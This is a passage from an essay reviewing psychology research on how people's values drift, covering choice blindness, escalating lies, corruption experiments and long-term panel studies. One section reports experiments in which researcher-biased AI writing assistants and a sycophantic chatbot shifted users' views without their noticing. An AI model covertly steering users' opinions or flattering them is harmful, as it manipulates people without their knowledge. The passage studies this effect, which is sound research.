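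Another way is to make sure that the choice can't reveal anything. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up for two thousandths of a second, and asked them to choose one by intuition. The screen actually showed meaningless strings of letters. People then gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to those that a computer had chosen for them. In a similar experiment by Nakamura and Kawabata, twenty participants picked whichever of two barely visible computer-generated faces they preferred, without knowing that the two were identical. The researchers then showed them two new faces and marked one as their choice. Participants liked that face better afterwards than they had before. The effect did not appear when other participants chose the face they did *not* prefer, or the rounder one, so merely picking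 out a face was not enough to produce it.

Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that avoided the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the usual designs. So choosing something seems to make people like it a little more. How long this lasts is less certain. Sharot and colleagues reported that the effect lasted about three years, which would make it very important for value drift. But in the comparison condition, people made their choices three years after the first ratings, when they may have chosen more or less carefully than at the start. Izuma and Murayama also note that the study did not report a significant difference between the two conditions at three years.

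### People who prize consistency

If a wish for consistency drives these effects, people who value consistency more should change more, as the unified loan officer might. In 1995, Robert Cialdini and colleagues published a questionnaire measuring how much people value consistency. They reported that high scorers showed the expected effects, including foot-in-the-door and dissonance, while low scorers mostly did not. This could explain why such effects appear in some studies and not others. But dissonance research had long relied on making people feel free to refuse, and this made no difference in the multilab replication. Vaidis and colleagues, who ran it, did not measure preference for consistency, so their results can't show whether high scorers were an exception.

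The free-choice design could mislead researchers here too. Izuma and Murayama's simulation produced a larger false effect when people's choices followed their real preferences more closely. People who value consistency may well choose that way, in which case they would seem to change more than others even if nobody's preferences changed. It is plausible that they do change more, but the evidence is weak.

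### Swapped photographs

In the experiments described so far, people knew what they had done. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested what happens when people are mistaken about what they chose. A researcher showed participants two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the researcher used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

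Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. Each person chose one face from each of twenty pairs and had to explain ten of the choices in writing, five of them after a swap. Participants noticed 27 of the 160 swaps (17%) at the time, and 12 people noticed at least one.

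The later questions produced much higher figures. When asked at the end whether there had been any problems, another 12 people described something like a swap. The researchers then said that some participants had had their choices swapped, and 26 people placed themselves in that group. Some may have noticed earlier and kept quiet, and others may have been guessing with hindsight. People who caught one swap did not reliably catch the others. Of the twelve who caught one, seven missed a later one, and only one person caught all five.

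In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) found that pupils were about as likely to miss a swapped choice when it mattered to them as when it didn't. They asked 87 German pupils to choose between items such as classroom chairs, and told some of them that the headmaster would use the answers to decide what to buy. When the computer showed the wrong chair, 11% of these pupils noticed at the time, compared with 10% of the others. In later questioning, the figures were 58% and 55%. Pupils with a stronger need for approval were no less likely to report a swap, which suggests that politeness doesn't explain why so many said nothing. In a different task, with toys, children aged seven to ten noticed about half the swaps.

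Taya and colleagues also tested whether the swaps changed people's preferences. About six minutes after choosing, participants rated each face separately. Twenty-five of them rated the faces again online, an average of 16 days later. The figures show how much higher participants rated the face they had actually chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

| After choosing | Same day | About 16 days later |
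|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained a swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the first day, explaining why they had chosen a face made people like it more relative to the other one, whether or not they had really chosen it. After a swap, they still preferred their original choice on average. Two weeks later, preferences looked the same across the three kinds of trial. Either something had drawn the preferences back, or the false belief about the choice had faded. With 25 people, the study could easily have missed a small lasting effect. The uncertainty in the averages for explained choices was about 0.11 either way, more than a third of the 0.30 by which the swap had reduced the preference on the first day.

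Changes in political attitudes may last longer. In a study reported in 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to political questions to express the opposite view. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When the researchers asked again later in the session, participants' attitudes had shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was larger among people asked to give arguments for the altered answer, which fits the essay experiment, where thinking of arguments seemed to be what mattered. But a week is short compared with the years that value drift is supposed to take, and a position on one political question is narrower than a value.

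Secretly changing people's answers can also change what they remember. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and had them mark on a scale how far they agreed with statements about it, such as that the older man wore glasses. The researchers then used hidden stickers to move three of each person's marks, by more than half the length of the scale on average, and discussed the answers with them. Most people failed to notice and justified answers they had never given. Most of these people later remembered the film in line with the altered answers, whereas few people changed their answers about details whose marks had not been moved.

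The participants had a record in their own handwriting, and when it changed, many of their memories changed to match. A written record such as a diary is therefore useful as a standard of comparison only if nobody edits it, including the person who wrote it.

People are harder to fool about some things than others. Stille and colleagues describe an earlier study that altered people's answers about times they had broken rules or norms. They missed only about 10% of the changes. Most of us probably know our own misdeeds better than we know which of two strangers' faces we preferred. The loan officer might therefore easily spot a false entry in her own history and still be unsure how she felt when she refused a particular borrower last spring.

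### Biased writing assistants

Choice blindness experiments rely on a card trick, but people now often write with software that suggests what to say. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

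According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice that the AI assistant was biased. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" and that people feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help. His team did not yet know how long the shift in opinions lasts.

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues published two more experiments, in which an assistant suggested biased ways to complete the sentences of 2,582 participants. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote among the topics. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*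 reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, which occurred even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions.

A pure self-perception account doesn't easily explain that last detail, because these people had not accepted any biased text from which to infer their views. Reading the suggestions may have been enough to influence them, but reading can't be the whole explanation, because beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reports that the assistant had a stronger influence than similar text that people simply read. Rahman and colleagues' participants also shifted more after chatting with an AI system than after reading a fixed text. A suggestion may work best while someone is still deciding what to say.

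Scientific American reports that participants tended not to think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own views had changed. They missed the overall change even though it was not tiny and they only had to remember what they had thought earlier in the same study. In the toy model's terms, their memories of their earlier views must have shifted to match their new ones within the session, unless they had never formed a clear view. The second possibility seems likely for many of them, because someone who has hardly thought about standardised testing has no earlier opinion to compare with the new one.

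### Whether a warning helps

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried to counter the bias by telling people about it. They warned some participants before the writing task and told others afterwards, but attitudes in both groups still shifted.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with its users. Labeling the chatbot only as an AI had no detectable effect. People who saw a label warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong trusted it less and thought it less objective. But this label did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence on how right they felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

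The blind-choice experiments suggest the same. In a further experiment, Nakamura and Kawabata told participants that their choices had really been random, and the participants still liked the "chosen" faces better than before. In Taya and colleagues' study, preferences shifted somewhat less when people had detected the swap, but there were too few such cases to tell whether detection was the reason.

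A person can evidently know about an influence and still be unable to correct for it, because a general warning isn't enough to work out how much their views have changed or in which direction. The loan officer might agree that sales targets change people and still not know which of her opinions to correct. A written record from her first week would probably help more, especially if it included her decisions on a few typical applicants. She could judge the same applicants again months later without looking at her first answers.

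### One step or several hundred

The students who argued for higher fees ended up about half a point more favourable to them than those who wrote about something else. The effect of one essay is a poor guide to the effect of many. At that rate, fifteen essays would take a student from firm opposition to the top of the scale, which is implausible because arguments run out and people get bored. The main experiments on essays, choices, swaps and writing assistants measured people minutes after a single session, and only some followed them for a week or two. Even Freedman and Fraser's experiment involved just one small request and one large one, about two weeks apart.

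The fading of an effect works like the restoring pull in the toy model, so how far repeated effects add up depends on how close together they come. Suppose that half of each effect is gone after a week. An act repeated monthly then moves an attitude at most about 1.05 times as far as a single act does, while one repeated daily moves it up to about 10.6 times as far. Taya and colleagues found no trace of a swap after two weeks, but we can't infer from this what a daily influence would do.

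That calculation assumes that the hundredth act has as much effect as the first. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the act many times. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closer to this than the studies above. Its participants judged 300 times whether a group of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. Each time, they saw a biased AI system's answer and could then change their own, which they did in about a third of the cases where the system disagreed with them. But these were judgements about pictures and didn't involve the participants' values. Experiments on dishonesty also repeat an act many times, and they do involve participants' moral standards. Experiments in which people argue, choose or write with an assistant mostly test one step over minutes or weeks, whereas the worry about value drift is about hundreds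 of steps over years.

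## Experiments on small wrongs that grow

Some experiments give people dozens of chances in a row to lie for a little money, so researchers can see whether the lies grow. Someone who gets away with a lie can tell the truth the next time, repeat the lie or tell a bigger one.

Accounts of large frauds often describe small beginnings. *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016) quotes what Bernard Madoff reportedly told his secretary about taking a few hundred or a few thousand dollars: "You get comfortable with that, and before you know it, it snowballs". In Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot says that people who evaded taxes, cheated on partners, doped or made up data also recall starting small. But such accounts leave out the many people who padded one expense claim and never went further. Offenders facing prison also have a reason to say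 that their crimes grew gradually, without their noticing.

### Sixty jars of pennies

Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, tested this on 55 people in London. Participants looked at photographs of glass jars holding between £15 and £35 in pennies, and advised a partner with a poorer view on how much each jar held. The partner was secretly working with the researchers. Participants believed that the partner thought accurate guesses paid them both, and so expected honest advice. In some blocks of 60 jars, participants stood to earn more if the partner guessed too high. In another block, accuracy paid best for both, so participants' advice showed what they thought each jar held. The researchers used these honest estimates to measure each lie in pounds.

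Participants overstated the amount by £7.11 on average when exaggerating paid them at their partner's expense, and by £12.84 when it paid them both. In both cases the exaggeration grew over the 60 jars. When exaggerating would have helped the partner but cost the participant money, participants hardly exaggerated, and the exaggeration didn't grow.

The correlation between a jar's place in the sequence and the average exaggeration was 0.66 when the partner lost and 0.83 when both gained. These correlations make the growth look steadier than it was, because averaging over 55 people smooths out most of the ups and downs in each person's lies. Engelmann and Fehr describe the increase as small but gradual.

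A follow-up with 25 people compared lies that helped only the participant with lies that helped only the partner. Both kinds started at about the same size, but only the selfish ones clearly grew. This happened whether people gained by overstating or understating the amount, so they weren't just getting tired or drifting towards bigger numbers. Nearly half of the participants suspected the research was about dishonesty or trust, but they behaved like the rest, and nobody guessed it was about lies getting bigger.

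### A weaker response to the same lie

Twenty-five of the 55 people did the task in a brain scanner. Garrett and colleagues looked at an area, mostly the amygdala, that earlier studies had linked with emotion. When people told selfish lies at the partner's expense, this area responded less to a lie of a given size late in the block than early on.

The researchers then tested whether a fall in the response was followed by a bigger lie. Suppose someone exaggerates by £4 and the scanner registers a response of 2 units, or 0.5 per pound. On the next jar they exaggerate by £5 and the response is 1.5 units, or 0.3 per pound, a fall of 0.2 per pound. The larger this fall, the more a person's exaggeration tended to rise on the jar after that.

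The size of the current lie enters both the fall in the brain response and the rise in dishonesty that the fall is supposed to predict, so the result could be an artefact. Garrett and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with each person's brain data paired with somebody else's lies, and more than 95% of these attempts failed to reproduce the result. That makes an artefact less likely, though 25 people is still a small sample for a finding of this kind.

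The weaker response is harder to interpret. A review called *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* suggests that the amygdala may encode moral standards, and that people tell bigger lies as those standards weaken. But the amygdala also responds to threats, so participants may have felt less guilty as the block went on, or less afraid of being found out. Garrett and colleagues themselves only speculate that emotion was dulled.

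Even if guilt did fade, a standard can outlast the feeling that usually goes with it, as with the paramedic who no longer feels sick at the sight of an injury. Engelmann and Fehr wanted later studies to track bodily arousal and ask whether people were aware of their falling standards. The jar experiment is much more relevant to whether small steps add up than to whether people notice the change.

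### When the lies do not grow

Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, also gave people many chances to lie, though mainly to test whether lying takes mental effort. Participants memorised a string of letters, rolled a die that only they could see and reported the number, believing that higher numbers paid more. Honest reports would average 3.5.

In the first experiment, 40 people reported 90 die rolls each. Honest reports would average about 3.5. Theirs averaged 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, so the dishonest excess fell from 0.32 to 0.20. That decline just missed statistical significance, but the margin of error on the change was about 0.12 either way, which leaves almost no room for an increase in dishonesty.

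Reis and colleagues thought that payment might explain the difference from the jar experiment. Their participants expected money for every roll, as long as they also remembered the right letter, whereas Garrett and colleagues paid for one jar chosen at random. People who see their earnings add up may lose interest in lying for more. The second experiment gave 46 people both schemes in turn. The researchers predicted that lying would decline when every roll counted and hold steady when only one did. Lying did not change significantly over time under either scheme, or in a third experiment with 66 people. Reis and colleagues acknowledge that the memory task may have hidden some escalation. Letters from earlier strings can interfere with remembering later ones, and if that interference built up, it could have reduced lying as the experiment went on.

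Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, tested the effect of payment again with a better way of detecting lies. They told students in China to throw an on-screen die in each of 20 rounds and write down the first result. They claimed that a programming fault kept the computer from storing it, but the computer did store it. When the students expected to be paid for one random round, more of them lied as the rounds went on. When they expected to be paid for all 20, lying rose and then fell.

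In the next two experiments, Wu and colleagues paid everyone the total and varied how satisfied people were with their pay. In the last one, students first said how much they would ideally earn, then received either 10% or 60% of that amount as a basic fee. On the straight lines fitted to the results, the share of poorly paid students who lied rose from about 13% in the first round to about 28% in the twentieth. Among the better paid, it fell from about 8% to between 2% and 3%.

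| Experiment | People | Payment | Lying over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett and colleagues, selfish lies about jars | 55 | One random jar | Grew |
| Reis and colleagues, first | 40 | Every roll | Fell slightly, not significantly |
| Reis and colleagues, second | 46 | Both schemes in turn | No significant change |
| Reis and colleagues, third | 66 | One random roll | No significant change |
| Wu and colleagues, first | 38 in each group | One random round, or the total | Grew with one round; rose and then fell with the total |
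| Wu and colleagues, second and third | 130 and 128 | The total, with a low or high basic fee | Grew with low fees; rose and then mostly fell with high ones |

The results don't clearly show that lies grow until people feel they have earned enough. That explanation would fit the loan officer, who never has enough because her targets rise every week. But the students with no basic fee in the second experiment had almost the same terms as those paid the total in the first, and lying kept growing in only one of these groups. Wu and colleagues suggest that having to add up their earnings every five rounds encouraged the later group to lie. In the second experiment, an analysis of all 20 rounds also found no significant difference in trend between the two fees, although other analyses did.

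A rising share of liars needn't mean that anyone's lies are escalating, either. Wu and colleagues recorded only whether each student lied in each round, and they analysed groups, not individuals. The same students may have lied more and more often, or new students may have started lying in each round. Only the first would be the accumulation within one person that value drift requires.

People may also save their cheating for the end. Wu and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Daniel Effron and colleagues in which people had 20 chances to lie and were paid the total. Lying declined while many rounds remained, then increased when people knew they had one chance left. This pattern could come from a wish not to miss the last opportunity, but not from a gradual loss of guilt.

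### Gradual and sudden temptation

*The slippery slope* (2015), by Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, reports four experiments in which people gave in to a large temptation more often when they had worked up to it than when they met it without warning. In one design, people solved puzzles over three rounds for rising rewards, and more of them lied as the rounds went on. Ordóñez, quoted by the business school UNC Kenan-Flagler, says people excuse a small act by telling themselves that no one got hurt or that everyone does it. The researchers' explanation, according to the Police Registration and Services Board, an Australian police body, is that small misdeeds are easier to justify, so people are more likely to talk themselves out of their standards when the misdeeds grow gradually.

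*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had already committed minor forms of it. The payoffs were the same either way, and people's opinions of the acts didn't explain the difference. The first experiment used a five-round auction game, according to Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, Köbis suggests that people may dislike being corrupt repeatedly and prefer to take the benefit all at once.

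To see why that could make sense, suppose every corrupt act causes a person 3 points of discomfort, plus 1 for each unit of its size. Going straight to an act of size 5 causes 8 points. Working up to it through acts of size 1, 2, 3 and 4 causes 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 30. So a person whose discomfort doesn't fade with repetition should go straight to the large act. But if every act halves the discomfort of the next, the act of size 5 causes only half a point after the four smaller ones, and the gradual route should lead to more severe corruption. The bribery experiments are therefore evidence against strong dulling, at least over a few rounds in one sitting.

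The two sets of experiments may disagree because they increased different things. In the puzzle task, the reward rose while the lie, a false report of one's own score, stayed much the same, whereas in the bribery game the act itself became worse. People may find it easier to continue with one kind of lie than to move from a minor offence to something they recognise as a different one. If so, gradual drift is most likely where no clear line separates one act from the next, as when the officer's targets rise slightly every week.

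Sudden corruption can do great harm, but the person will almost certainly notice it. It is also less likely to reflect a change in values, because the person's values have had no time to change. Someone who takes one large bribe may have been willing to take it all along.

One of the experiments by Welsh and colleagues also tested a remedy. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that thinking about risk and bad outcomes just before an opportunity to cheat prevented cheating. This looks more promising than the warnings that failed to protect people from biased writing assistants. But the remedy might work only by reminding people that they could get caught. If so, it would stop them from cheating without restoring any value that had weakened.

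### Watching someone else slip

In 2009, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman published experiments suggesting that colleagues may not notice the gradual changes that people miss in themselves. Participants acted as watchdogs over another person's estimates, including estimates of the money in jars. They were less likely to object when the other person's dishonesty increased gradually than when it increased suddenly.

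Harvard has since found that Gino committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies, and revoked her tenure in 2025. This doesn't show that anything is wrong with the 2009 data, but the study's result shouldn't carry much weight unless independent researchers can reproduce it.

The idea is plausible because a watchdog who compares each estimate with the one before is in the same position as the person in the toy model who compares each day with yesterday. The loan officer's colleague at the next desk sees every small change but may miss how much they add up to. The colleague also works under the same targets, so their standards may be shifting along with hers. A former colleague who visits once a year, or an auditor who compares this month's loans with those from her first month, is better placed to notice the change.

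### When clear cases become rare

A person's idea of what counts as wrong can also shift. David Levari and colleagues showed this in 2018 with experiments in which people repeatedly sorted things into categories. In one, people judged whether dots were blue or purple, and when blue dots became rare, they began calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. In others, people saw neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and rejected harmless research proposals when unethical ones became rare. The shift happened even when the researchers had warned people about it or paid them to resist it.

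These people became stricter, whereas the worry about small wrongs is that people become more lenient. But if people judge cases partly by comparison with others they have seen recently, they should become more lenient when bad cases become common. Suppose the officer scores applicants from 0 to 100 for risk and refuses the riskiest fifth. If the scores are spread evenly, she refuses anyone above 80. If the bank starts sending her only applicants between 50 and 100, also evenly spread, she refuses only those above 90. She still refuses one applicant in five, so by her own count she is as strict as before.

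The loan officer's standard could shift in this way even if she cared about borrowers as much as before. She need not have done anything wrong herself, because seeing other officers' loans would have the same effect. A fixed limit, such as a rule that repayments may take no more than a third of a borrower's income, would stop her standard from moving with the applicants. It is less clear whether people's standards for their own conduct shift in the same way, since they give up nothing by judging dots or other people's proposals.

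### Dulled feeling, a moving boundary or a lesson learned

A person's lies could grow for at least three reasons. The feeling that holds the person back from lying may fade, they may come to count fewer things as lies, or they may learn that lying is safe and benefits them.

Learning that lying pays changes a person's beliefs but not their values. They may care about money and honesty in the same proportions after the experiment as before it, and just have better information. Participants in Garrett and colleagues' experiment couldn't learn this from their earnings, because nobody told them how much any lie had earned. But they could learn that their partner never objected. Less fear of exposure would explain why selfish lies grew but lies for the partner's benefit didn't, since people had nothing to gain by making those bigger.

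A moving boundary is closer to a change in values, because the person may still rank honesty first on a questionnaire but count fewer acts as dishonest than before. If the new boundary lasts and applies outside the experiment, it seems right to say that they now value something different under the same name. Dulled feeling is in between. The value is intact if the person would still condemn the lie on reflection, but it weakens along with the feeling if they have no other guide.

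To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give one group 60 jars with rewards for lying and another group 60 with rewards for accuracy. Before and after, they would ask all participants how much money they would want for telling one particular lie, with the payment fixed and secrecy guaranteed so that nobody could ask for less merely because they had learned that lying was safe. The researchers would also have participants judge strangers' lies, measure participants' arousal through the skin while they told a blatant lie, and repeat everything after a week.

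| Measure | If feeling dulls | If the boundary moves | If people learn that lying is safe and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a lie with guaranteed secrecy | Falls | Falls for borderline lies only | Stays the same |
| Judgement of a stranger's borderline lie | Mostly stays the same | Becomes more lenient | Stays the same |
| Arousal during a blatant lie | Falls | Stays the same | Falls if it came from fear of exposure |
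| After a week without lying | The feeling probably returns | The boundary may stay until new examples move it | The lesson remains |

More than one of these could happen at once, so researchers would have to take the measures together. A lower price would be the strongest evidence of a change in values if it also appeared in an unrelated situation, such as whether people hand back extra change in a shop, and if it was still there a week later.

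Researchers could use the same experiment to test whether people notice their exaggeration growing. At the end, they would ask participants how much they had exaggerated about the first few jars and compare the answers with what was recorded. Someone who began by exaggerating by £2, reached £10 and now remembers beginning at £8 would recall a rise of only £2, and so would have little evidence of having changed.

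## Studies that follow people for years

Researchers measure how much people's values change over ten years by running panel studies, which ask the same people the same questions repeatedly. Laboratory experiments rarely last long enough to show this.

Many of these studies use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle. People who care about one value tend to care about its neighbours too, and less about the values opposite it. The values fall into four broad groups: openness to change, conservation (security, conformity and tradition), self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (caring about people close to you and about everyone else). Researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings, so each score measures how much the person cares about one value relative to the others.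 A value's score can therefore fall because the others have risen, which is the reordering that Jurczyk calls hierarchical drift.

### How far values move

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Those born after 1979 changed most. According to the fitted trends, relative to their other values, the importance they gave to "an exciting life" fell by roughly half a point over the twelve years, and the importance they gave to security rose by about a third of a point. Older generations mostly moved in the same directions but less far. The average importance of achievement, hedonism and conformity didn't change in any generation.

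Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German panels. One followed 242 highly educated supporters of the peace movement from about age 28 to about 46. Their conservation values rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale, and the other groups of values changed less. In the second panel, of nearly 20,000 people from the general population, conservation also rose with age, as did self-transcendence, while self-enhancement fell. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found that people became less materialistic and self-interested over three years. If everyday life generally made people care less about others, we would expect these averages to move the other way. But growing older may make people kinder on average while particular jobs make some of them more callous.

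Researchers also look at whether people keep their place relative to each other. If everyone did, the correlation between two surveys would be 1. In the Dutch panel it averaged 0.53 between neighbouring surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Much of the gap between 0.44 and 1 probably comes from moods, vague questions and careless answers rather than real change, because most of it already appears between neighbouring surveys.

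Comparing the two figures gives a rough estimate of lasting change. Suppose that noise reduces every correlation by the same proportion, and that lasting change reduces it by a fixed percentage for each year between surveys. Neighbouring surveys were two years apart on average, so under these assumptions the loss is about 1.9% a year, which leaves a noise-free correlation of about 0.80 after twelve years. That is high, but about one person in three still moved by more than 0.63 standard deviations relative to everyone else. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) makes a similar comparison with much older data, using retests after one year and the psychologist Lowell Kelly's retests of couples he had first tested in the 1930s, some twenty years earlier. It also finds that values are not perfectly stable.

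A third measure is the order in which each person ranks their own values. Leijen and colleagues compared everyone's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, which corresponds to each value moving about two places. For a quarter of the participants it was below 0.47, which corresponds to nearly three places or more. A random reshuffle would move each value between three and four places. Some of this movement is noise too. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues tested 270 young adults three times at four-year intervals. A quarter of them had correlations of 0.45 or lower over the first interval and 0.61 or lower over the second, so their values seem to have been settling.

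The Dutch figures may understate the change. Of the 6,700 people who answered the questions about values in 2008, fewer than a quarter completed all seven surveys. Those who did were older than average, and older people changed less.

### When the average stands still

A group's average can stay the same even if half its members come to care more about conformity and the other half less. This apparently happened in the Dutch panel. The average importance of conformity stayed flat, but the correlation between people's scores in two surveys fell from about 0.50 for neighbouring surveys to 0.43 for surveys twelve years apart.

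*Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* shows this more directly because it used a statistical model that separates change from much of the measurement error. The average change in openness between two surveys was 0.00, but individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.52 on the study's scale. If individual changes followed a bell curve, about a third of participants moved up or down by more than 0.52.

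Steady drift can be large for some individuals even when it explains little of the variation in a study's scores. Among the German peace activists, more than 40% of the variation came from differences between the answers that the same person gave in different years. Steady individual trends accounted for only about 3% to 5.5%, and the rest was ups and downs, including noise. The share for trends is small mainly because people differed so much to begin with and their answers were so noisy. Smallenbroek and colleagues also report that people's trends varied with a standard deviation of about 0.17 points per four years, or about 0.77 points over eighteen years. Roughly one activist in three would therefore have drifted at least 0.77 points above or below the average trend, while the average rise in conservation was only 0.49.

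The evidence over longer periods is about personality traits, which describe how people typically think, feel and behave, rather than values, which describe what they find important. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) compared people's descriptions of themselves fifty years apart. Depending on the trait, between 20% and 60% of people had changed by more than measurement error would explain.

In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that the more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be. Strong personality traits were no more stable than weak ones, so the pattern in values probably doesn't just reflect how people use rating scales. Someone who values helping others above all else may therefore be less likely to drift away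 from it than someone who ranks it fifth.

*Value incoherence precedes value change* bears on whether unified agents are safer. It combined 13 samples of children and adolescents, 7,126 in all, and measured how well each person's values fitted the usual pattern, in which opposite values don't both rank high. Participants whose values fitted this pattern poorly changed their values more afterwards. Conflicting values may be easier to shift, or people may try to resolve the conflict. Some participants may also have answered carelessly, giving incoherent answers the first time and different ones the next.

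### What people believe about change

If people assume that personality hardly changes, they may not look for changes in themselves. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 American adults to rate how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90, from 0 ("not at all") to 11 ("a lot"). The list included five broad personality traits, self-esteem, health and income. The five traits averaged 5.37, and people rated them lower than nearly everything else. Extraversion scored 0.93 standard deviations below the average of the 20 other characteristics. Conscientiousness had the smallest gap of the five traits, at 0.43 standard deviations.

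Wright and colleagues then estimated actual changes from eight panel studies in four countries, with 166,971 participants. The traits changed about as much as most of the other characteristics. Between ages 15 and 90, at most four of the 27 other characteristics changed significantly more than any given trait. People had rated self-esteem as changing more than conscientiousness, for example, but conscientiousness rose by 0.48 standard deviations and self-esteem by 0.22.

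People underestimated how much traits change compared with other things. The study can't show whether they underestimated it in absolute terms, because a rating of 5.37 has no equivalent in standard deviations. They were also right about a good deal, since their ratings correlated 0.59 with the measured changes from youth to old age. The questions were about people in general and didn't cover basic values. Wright and colleagues note that people usually expect to change less than others will, so the misperception could be worse when people think about their own lives.

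### Perceived and measured change

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to compare the changes people saw in themselves with before-and-after measurements. Gander and Wagner (2021), in *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events*, contacted German speakers who had filled in a questionnaire on 24 character strengths, such as kindness and honesty, up to a year and a half before the pandemic. After the first wave of infections, 366 of them described how they had changed since before the crisis, and most also described changes in someone close to them. The original questionnaire was filled in again by 150 people. Character strengths are traits that people regard as morally good, so they are closer to values than extraversion is.

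On average, participants thought they had grown in 21 of the 24 strengths, but the repeated questionnaire showed increases in only two, prudence and humility. The table gives selected results in standardised units.

| Strength | Change seen in oneself | Change seen in a close other | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Appreciation of beauty | 0.81 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
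| Humility | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Prudence | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Kindness | 0.47 | 0.38 | −0.16 |

People who believed they had grown in a particular strength were hardly more likely to score higher on it than before. The median correlation between perceived and measured change was 0.07.

Part of the mismatch is statistical, because the difference between two questionnaire scores contains the noise from both. Suppose that 80% of the variance in each score is real, which is about right for this questionnaire, and that scores from the two occasions correlate 0.7, which is an invented figure. Then only (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or a third, of the variance in the differences is real. Even if people perceived their own changes perfectly, their reports could correlate only about 0.58 (the square root of a third) with the measured changes, though that is still far above 0.07.

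The questionnaire could also have missed real changes. People who become more grateful may expect more gratitude of themselves and give themselves the same score as before. This is the moving boundary from the experiments on lying, and it can hide a change from a researcher as well as from the person. But it would be a coincidence if higher expectations had cancelled out growth in nearly every strength. It seems more likely that people shared beliefs about how lockdown changes character. They largely agreed about which strengths had grown in themselves and in those close to them, but neither set of answers matched the measured changes.

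These people mostly saw changes that the questionnaire did not find. The worry about value drift is the opposite, that people miss changes that did happen. Both are possible if people's sense of having changed depends little on how much they have changed.

Other people's reports may not solve the problem. For *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* (2022), Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung followed 259 American students from their first year of college to their third, with 150 left by the fourth survey. The students and people who knew them well, such as friends and relatives, described the students' personalities. Traits hardly changed on average, but about half of the students had a noticeably different combination of traits at the end, by a standard meant to allow for measurement error.

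At the start, students and acquaintances agreed fairly well about what each student was like, but they did not agree about how the student changed. For every trait, students who reported a larger increase were no more likely to have acquaintances who also reported one. A year and a half may be too short for changes large enough to detect despite the noise in both sets of reports. Friends at the same college may also have been changing along with the students, as the loan officer's colleague might. If so, relatives should have been better judges of change, but Nguyen and colleagues found no evidence that they were.

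### Remembering an earlier view

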